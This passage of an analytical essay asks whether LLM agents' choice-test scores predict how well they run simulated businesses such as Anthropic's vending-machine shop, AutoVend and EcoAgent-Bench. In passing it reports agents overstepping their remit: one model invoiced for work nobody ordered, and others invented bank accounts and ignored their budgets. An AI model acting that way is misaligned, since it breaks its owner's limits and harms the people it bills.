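A model without instructions about risk falls back on its default attitude, which varies from model to model and, in some models, with the layout of the question. The question of whose wishes count is odd because Anthropic's prompt made the model itself the owner of the vending machine. A human owner is free to sell snacks to friends at a loss, but the model had been given a task and had nobody above it whose wishes it could consult, at least until Anthropic added a supervisor.

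### One discount, three goals

Suppose a shop buys a snack for $3 and sells it for $4. Ten people who won't pay $4 ask for half price, and the agent agrees. The shop takes in $20 for goods that cost $30, so it loses $10 this week.

Some of the ten may like the snack enough to come back and buy one a week at full price, which earns the shop $1 each time. If the shop stays open for ten more weeks, one returning customer is enough to break even, and two bring a $10 profit. If it closes in two weeks, five would have to return for it to break even.

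Suppose the agent also cares about the customers. If each of them would have paid up to $3.50, paying $2 leaves each one $1.50 better off, or $15 in total. An agent that values a customer's dollar as much as the shop's counts a net gain of $5, even if nobody returns.

| What the agent tries to increase | Nobody returns | Two people return |
|---|---|---|
| This week's profit | −$10 | −$10 |
| Profit over this week and the next ten | −$10 | +$10 |
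| This week's profit plus the customers' gains this week | +$5 | +$5 |

The same ten sales at $2 could come from a generous agent, from one that correctly expects customers to return, or from one that wrongly expects them to. The agent might also never have looked up the cost, or have known the price was a mistake and given in to pressure. The till record would be identical in every case, and another hundred sales under the same conditions wouldn't help to tell these agents apart.

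Changing the conditions would help show why an agent gives discounts that lose money. An agent that didn't know the cost should stop when it sees the cost next to the price. One that is counting on repeat business should stop when it learns that the shop is about to close. A generous agent and one that gives in to pressure would both continue in either case, but only the generous one would also lower prices for customers who never ask.

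Anthropic has offered two explanations for its shop's discounts that differ in this way. It first speculated that training had made the model too willing to agree to requests, and later compared the models to a friend who wants to be nice. The evidence fits the first explanation a little better. Staff talked the agent into discount codes, and other people then used those discounts to bring down prices it had already quoted them. The agent also didn't tell customers that they could get Coke Zero free from the staff fridge, though a friend would have.

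A different goal could explain the shop's discounts and giveaways, but a few of its other decisions were wrong under any of these goals. Selling the soft drinks for any price between $15 and $100, ignoring shipping, would have pleased both the customer and the owner. Sending payments to an account that didn't exist helped nobody.

### Estimating goals and mistakes together

Researchers can also try to separate a model's goals from its mistakes statistically. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three open models play short games with a scripted partner. In one game, each player gets 10 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a common project.

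Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. Contributing all ten tokens then leaves the model 4 tokens worse off and the partner 8 better off. If the model puts a weight of a on the partner's payoff and 1 − a on its own, it should contribute when 8a is greater than 4(1 − a), that is, when a is above one third.

A selfish model might also contribute. If its partner copies the model's previous move, giving up 4 tokens now brings back 8 in the next round. A contribution can therefore come from kindness or from selfish planning, and keeping the tokens can come from selfishness and a failure to plan ahead. The discount is ambiguous in the same way, because a selfish agent might offer it to bring customers back.

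Abels and colleagues fit two sets of numbers to a model's choices at the same time. The first set describes what it wants, through weights on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality between the two and an environmental outcome. The second describes how it falls short of getting it:

| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | How reliably the model picks the option it values more |
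| Discounting | How little later rounds count |
| Short-sightedness | How often it considers only the current round |
| Repetition | How strongly it tends to repeat its last move |
| Lapses | How often it chooses at random |

A change in one set can have the same effect on choices as a change in the other. Leaving aside the other mistakes, the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference in value multiplied by the precision. A model that values the first option 1 unit more than the second and has a precision of 2 chooses it 88% of the time, as does a model that values it 2 units more and has a precision of 1. The researchers remove this particular ambiguity by making the weights add up to one.

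The researchers collected the models' choices in 500 versions of each of three games, with different payoffs, partners and numbers of rounds. They also gave the models 15 conventional choice tests, which ask for one-off decisions such as how to divide money with a stranger. All three models gave the other person's payoff about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted.

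This is the opposite of what Anthropic saw in its shop, where the agent was too generous. The models and situations were different, and a scripted partner doesn't plead for a discount. But the contrast suggests that a model isn't simply generous or selfish.

Stating the goal helped more in some games than in others. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.88 in the contribution game, but only 0.42 in a game about harvesting a shared resource. The last figure may be low partly because the weight is hard to estimate in that game, where moderate harvesting can serve both money and the environment.

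Models fitted in this way predicted new choices better than the alternatives did. One alternative assumed that the language models pursued exactly the goal in their instructions, and another assumed that they made almost no mistakes. So the choices seem to reflect both a different goal and imperfect decisions. However, the researchers acknowledge that better predictions don't prove that they have separated the two effects correctly. They also told the language models exactly how the partner would behave. A shopkeeper has to guess how customers will behave, so wrong beliefs are a third possible explanation for a shopkeeper's choices.

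A litmus test is a simpler way to learn what a model favours. It gives the model two conflicting goals and measures how the model trades them off, without treating any trade-off as correct. For example, an agent with ten fans to sell in a heatwave might be told both to raise revenue and to treat customers equally. It could sell to the highest bidders or charge everyone the same.

The result means little unless the agent can pursue each goal separately. If it can't raise revenue even when that is its only instruction, its equal prices may reflect a lack of skill rather than a preference for equality. A good litmus test therefore also includes runs with a single goal, which do have right answers. Even so, the test measures how a model handles a conflict it has been told about, whereas the shop's agent had to notice for itself that a discount set the customers' interests against the owner's.

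### A price list and a budget

If the main problem were a missing goal, agents should do well once they are given one. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks, nearly all of them questions, along with a budget and a list of prices. Searching local documents costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, a deep research tool 260, and asking a human 520.

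The researchers define the value of an attempt with a formula in which C is the amount spent:

- a correct answer within the budget is worth R − λC
- a failure within the budget is worth −λC
- going over the budget is worth minus infinity

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight on costs. The agents could see the prices and the budget. The paper's main text doesn't mention showing them the formula, and it gives no values for R or λ.

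These missing values determine whether an agent should attempt the questions that require the deep research tool, which cost about 322 units each to answer. If a correct answer is worth 1,000 units of spending, the agent gains 678 by buying it, but if it is worth only 300, the agent loses 22 and should not start. Wu and colleagues count a failure to buy the research as a mistake, which assumes that the answer is worth the price. An agent could reasonably have inferred this from a budget of 480, but a spending limit doesn't specify what the answer is worth.

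These are the results for the three models that used the priced tools directly:

| | Average spending per task | Correct and within budget | Spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97 | 3.9% | about 2,490 |
| Claude Sonnet | 207 | 24.0% | about 860 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 268 | 17.4% | about 1,540 |

GPT-5.4 got the least for its money, even though it looks thrifty. In the main test, it never bought deep research for the 115 questions that required it. Wu and colleagues then repeated these questions with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. GPT-5.4 could not afford the research at 202 units and correctly never bought it. It bought the research once at 370 units and three times at 644.

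One question was which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. With a budget of 480 units, GPT-5.4 spent 228 on local and web searches and then gave up. The remaining 252 units were 8 too few for the research tool that would have found the answer (Marvel). GPT-5.4 should have used the research tool sooner if the answer was worth the units, or stopped sooner if it wasn't.

The other two models had the opposite problem. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99% of the time. No value of R would justify this, because overspending is worth minus infinity. When the budget for these questions rose from 90 to 480, Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%, although the questions still didn't require it.

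The rules were strict, however. In Wu and colleagues' example, a simple scripted policy used 82 units of a 90-unit budget, so one more search would have exceeded the limit. Few owners would consider a correct answer for 100 units infinitely worse than no answer. The three models were also not the newest, and each had only one attempt per question at a given budget. Newer models run as coding agents answered far more questions correctly, up to 65% for Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers could not reconstruct which priced actions those agents took, so the result doesn't show that they spent well.

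Other studies have found the same weakness. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini broke its budget in 32.8% of tasks even with explicit feedback about costs. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that models did not reliably cut their tool use as tools became more expensive, although they had information about the cost and the remaining budget.

Stronger models may not solve this on their own. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to keep estimating how much more they would need to spend and to raise an alarm if they were unlikely to finish. How well an agent did this correlated only weakly with its general strength (about 0.35).

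Training seems to help agents adapt to a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents often overspent when a budget appeared only in the prompt, but learned to adapt once overspending had consequences during training. This carried over to new budgets and a different environment. The best method depended on whether the developer cared more about finishing tasks or staying within the budget, so someone still had to decide how bad overspending was.

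AutoVend is stronger evidence that an unstated goal can't fully explain poor management, because its agents had the full definition of the goal. Four of the five models still earned less than a textbook rule, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's empty machines make no sense under any reading of "maximize net assets".

A model can also be given one goal in its prompt and pursue another that it picked up in training, such as finishing quickly. Kimi K3, which earned the least, made fewer than three tool calls a day, including the one that ended the day. But saving effort explains at most a small part of the differences in earnings, because GLM-5.3-Flash made fewer than four calls a day and earned more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which made about twelve.

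### Who should fill the gaps?

The owners' vague instructions are probably to blame for at least some of the failures in real businesses. Companies tell a new shop manager who may approve a discount, what margin to aim for and when to give refunds, rather than providing only two sentences of instructions and a credit card. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic found that better prompts helped curb unwise discounts, which suggests the model could follow a sensible policy.

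More specific instructions can also make results worse if they set the wrong target. Anthropic's examples of targets the supervising agent could set include selling 100 items in a week and making no sales at a loss. An agent can meet the first by selling below cost and the second by selling nothing. Neither target covers refunds, which rose under the supervisor.

But a competent manager fills most of these gaps without help. Nobody has to tell a shopkeeper to find out what a metal cube costs before quoting a price. Even a generous shopkeeper would want to know how much they were giving away. When the instructions really are unclear, a manager can ask, and Anthropic's prompt told the agent that it could ask Andon Labs questions for free.

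No owner could write down every limit on how an agent may make money. Qwen 3.8 had a clear instruction to make as much money as it could, and it sent invoices for work nobody had ordered. It needed to understand that the owner wanted only money the business had earned; a more precise definition of profit would not have stopped it.

Both sides are right about different decisions. Vague instructions plausibly explain an agent's discounts and refunds, because reasonable people could disagree about how much a shop should give up for goodwill. They are a poor excuse for leaving machines empty, inventing bank accounts or not reading price lists.

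The owner can decide what generosity is worth and limit discounts to, say, $20 a week. But agents often ignored the budgets in their prompts, so it would be safer to have the till block further discounts once the $20 is gone.

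## Do good choice-test scores predict good business management?

No published study appears to have scored the same models on a choice experiment and on running a business, so nobody can say how well one predicts the other. Indirect evidence suggests that test scores predict performance on fairly similar tasks but are often poor predictors for less similar ones.

### From lotteries to advice

The closest study compares choice tests with advice rather than management. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured the risk attitudes of 54 models in three ways. The models answered surveys about activities such as skydiving, chose between lotteries and sure amounts, and gave advice on people's real dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. The researchers dropped 25 models whose answers were too incompetent or erratic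 to interpret.

Among the other 29 models, those that described themselves as bolder in the surveys also gave riskier advice. A model that scored one point higher on a seven-point survey recommended the riskier course about 5 percentage points more often. Lottery choices did not predict advice, even though the researchers worded the lottery questions as requests for advice too. The pattern was similar in people, whose survey answers predicted which advice they preferred while their lottery choices did not.

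Part of the problem is that small lotteries barely distinguish one model from another. When the prize was $10, models often treated the question as a maths problem and chose the option with the higher expected value. A test on which most models get the same score can't predict differences in how they run a business, and those differences are large. In *Business Arena*, where 15 models each ran a simulated import-export shop, average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488. But even with prizes of $1,000 or more, when the models did choose differently, their choices didn't predict their advice.

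A consistent ranking of outcomes may also have little effect on the quality of a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one in 51.2% of decided cases, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead added a plea for effort, the judges preferred that version 76.8% of the time, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell.

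This result applies only loosely to running a shop, where profit is the task and not a reward for doing another task. But it does show that a model can reliably pick the better of two outcomes when asked and still not work harder to bring it about.

A model's behavior in one task predicts its behavior in another better when the tasks are similar. Abels and colleagues found that models were generous in choice tests but selfish in games. They also used the goals and errors estimated from one game to predict choices in another, and these predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that a model perfectly pursued the goal in its instructions. A business owner would therefore probably learn more from trying a model in a similar shop than from testing it on a set of lotteries, although model rankings differ even between simulated businesses.

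### What a correlation across models would show

If a study of 30 models found that those with higher choice-test scores also earned more when running a business, an owner could use the scores to pick a model. But the result would not show that better choices cause better management, because more capable models tend to do better at both. If general capability has a correlation of 0.7 with choice scores and 0.7 with profit, the scores and profit will have a correlation of about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 even if nothing else connects them.

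More capable models do seem to score better on choice tests. Fish and colleagues compared their results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and found that more capable models had more coherent risk preferences on all eight of their tests, though the link was weaker for the small lotteries.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasting in simulated worlds, illustrates how much a shared cause can matter. Its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with scores for forecasting real data, and an almost identical one, 0.634, with general capability. Real forecasting had a correlation of 0.681 with capability. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third factor gives

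(0.63 − 0.634 × 0.681) / √((1 − 0.634²) × (1 − 0.681²)) ≈ 0.35

Almost half of the original correlation disappears. The 0.35 is a rough estimate because the three figures come from slightly different sets of 23 to 31 models. With so few models, the true value could be zero.

Small samples make this much worse. With five models, as in AutoVend, even a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. Models from the same company also tend to resemble each other, so 30 models from six companies provide less information than 30 independent observations.

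It is easy to find two models where the one with more consistent choices earns less in business. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15. Rewording and reordering the question hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's choices. For Claude Opus 5, the sure amount that it treated as equal to the gamble shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its numbers show the opposite.) Yet Opus 5 earned more in Vending-Bench 2, about $11,200 compared with $9,600 for Sol. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but one such pair can change the sign of a correlation across five models.

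A stable score can even reflect a trait that is undesirable in a manager. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute newer models' stability to calculating expected value in every setting. They also report that GPT-5.6 Sol was surprisingly insensitive to details such as legal constraints, which a shop manager should react to.

### Half a percent a day

Suppose an agent's mistakes cost a shop 0.5% of its capital every day. A shop that starts with $1,000 loses $5 on the first day and has about $406 left after 180 days ($1,000 × 0.995¹⁸⁰).

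A choice test could easily miss an error of this size. A CCEI of 0.995 loosely corresponds to wasting 0.5% of a budget, and a score that high would have been above the human average in all four domains of the GPT-3.5 experiment.

The 41% figure assumes that the errors neither cancel out nor get corrected. Changing either assumption changes the result completely:

| What happens to the error | Capital left from $1,000 |
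|---|---|
| It costs 0.5% on all 180 days | $406 |
| The agent corrects it after 30 days | $860 |
| It costs 0.5% on half the days and gains 0.5% on the others | $998 |

The calculation also assumes that the loss stays proportional to the shop's capital. This is more realistic for a shop that reinvests everything it earns than for a single vending machine, whose sales are limited no matter how much capital its owner has.

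Agents sometimes correct their errors quickly and sometimes not for months. *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online store, includes examples of both. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the last day and stopped filling empty product slots on day 282, but it noticed the mistake once the simulation passed that date. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones, an error that no passing date would reveal. Each product's demand was independent, and the number of products on sale fell from 47 on day 54 to three on day 322.

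Some agents also fail to improve with practice. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases, in which an agent again bought the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. An agent that overpays slightly each time fits the first row of the table, at least for that part of its spending.

### The differences one at a time

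Choice experiments and businesses differ in at least five ways that could explain why a model does well in one and badly in the other. Researchers have changed only some of these on their own:

| Difference | Closest experiment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Options given or invented | Raman and colleagues hid the four answers until the model had finished reasoning | They used exam questions, not a business |
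| One decision or thousands | None found | Everything |
| Immediate or delayed feedback | Bansal and colleagues compared businesses in which short deliveries did and did not reduce later orders | They removed the consequence, not the delay |
| Fixed prices or people who bargain and deceive | Anthropic's Project Deal gave the same people a stronger or weaker model | Every run involved bargaining |
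| Stated or unstated goal | Abels and colleagues compared models with and without instructions about what to value | The games lasted at most five rounds |

Hiding the options reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on profit questions almost to the level of guessing, so the ability to invent options probably matters. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on constructing a plan for moving money between a company's divisions, rather than picking one from a list. Their average scores were 79 to 93 out of 100 for obeying the rules and 58 to 70 for judging how bold the plan should be. The experiment had no version with listed plans, so it can't show how much having to invent a plan affected the scores. Oddly, two of the models did best on the scenarios designed to be hardest, and each model attempted each of the 13 scenarios only once.

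Several benchmarks show that agents struggle over long periods, but not whether the length itself is the cause. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) contrasts agents' growing skill at short, isolated tasks with their difficulties in running a simulated startup for 500 days. The startup also involves noisy data, changing conditions and many connected decisions, any of which could cause these difficulties.

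Delayed feedback is a plausible cause of bad purchasing. In the supermarket simulation by Zhang and colleagues, where the costs of a poor supplier show up late, no agent chose the highest-quality supplier more than about 35% of the time. But quality was also harder to observe than price, so the delay may not have been the main problem.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. Its agents bid for work in a simulated job market and could skip a round of bidding to train. When the fee was flat, good work raised an agent's earnings only later, by improving its reputation. When the researchers tied each payment to the quality of the work, agents trained more over time. This shows that agents respond to the incentive, but the change made good work pay more as well as sooner.

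The same researchers also showed agents the previous round's winning prices in some markets but not in others. Agents undercut each other more and trained less when they could see the prices. Competitors' behavior can therefore change how an agent manages its business even when its model and prompt stay the same. A choice test with fixed payoffs cannot measure this effect.

A stated attitude to risk doesn't reliably control what an agent does either. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) tested this in simulated financial markets by changing only the risk profile in an agent's prompt, through five steps from bold to cautious. Average orders generally became smaller as the profile became more cautious, but in five of six combinations of trading system and investor type, at least one step made them larger.

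### Does training on choices carry over?

Researchers could train one model to make better choices, change nothing else, and see whether it then runs a shop better. This would be a better test of whether better choices cause better management than comparing different models.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports the first half of such an experiment. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, and that attitude carried over to new portfolios. They did not test the model in a business. Transfer to a business would be harder because they trained the model to give immediate one-letter answers, which they compare to fast, intuitive thinking in people. A business agent usually reasons at length before it acts, and that reasoning might override the trained attitude.

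Training on actions has had somewhat broader effects. The agents described earlier that learned to respect spending limits also respected them in a different environment, but they had practised spending within a budget rather than answering questions about one.

A prompt can also improve business results without training. Chiu and colleagues prompted agents to assess their own skills, consider their rivals and plan ahead. These agents won 1.5 times the market share of agents that used the same model with standard prompts. A choice-test score for the model alone would not reflect this difference.

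### A study that could settle the question

A decisive study would use one model, give it one stated goal and change one thing at a time. AutoVend would be a good starting point because it has a clear goal, a textbook rule for comparison and demand shocks that researchers can replay. They could compare the normal version with five others:

- **Options:** each morning, the agent picks from a short list of orders and prices that includes a very good one.
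- **Length:** the agent manages a single day, and the textbook rule manages the other 179.
- **Feedback:** the agent learns the estimated long-term effect of each decision the next morning.
- **People:** suppliers haggle, and some of them cheat.
- **Goal:** the prompt says only to run the shop well.

The single-day version would test whether small errors accumulate into the shortfall of a full run. If the losses from individual days add up to roughly that shortfall, small errors are enough to explain it. If the full run is much worse, something must go wrong over time, such as forgetting or giving up. The version with a vague goal is harder to interpret, because lower profits might reflect a different goal rather than worse management.

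The researchers should also turn a few hundred decisions from the full runs into ordinary choice questions, with all the relevant figures in the prompt. If the model answers correctly where it had decided badly in the shop, it can make the choice but failed to find the figures, notice that a decision was needed, or act on it. Profit alone can't show this. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) points out that outcomes in simulated commerce don't show whether a system behaved in the way needed to interpret those outcomes.

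*CEO Arena* (2026) already uses part of this approach. Eight models run competing companies for 500 simulated days, and the researchers replace one model at a time with a fixed rule in the same position. This isolates the effect of the manager, but not the effect of any particular difference between a choice test and a business.

The full study would cost about $29,000, based on 20 runs of each of six versions at the $240 per run that GPT-6.1 Sol cost. Twenty runs per version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in final assets if results vary by about 11% between runs, as they did for several models in AutoVend. Repeating the study with other models would show whether the same changes help them too. Differences in general capability could not explain the effects, because each model would be compared only with itself.
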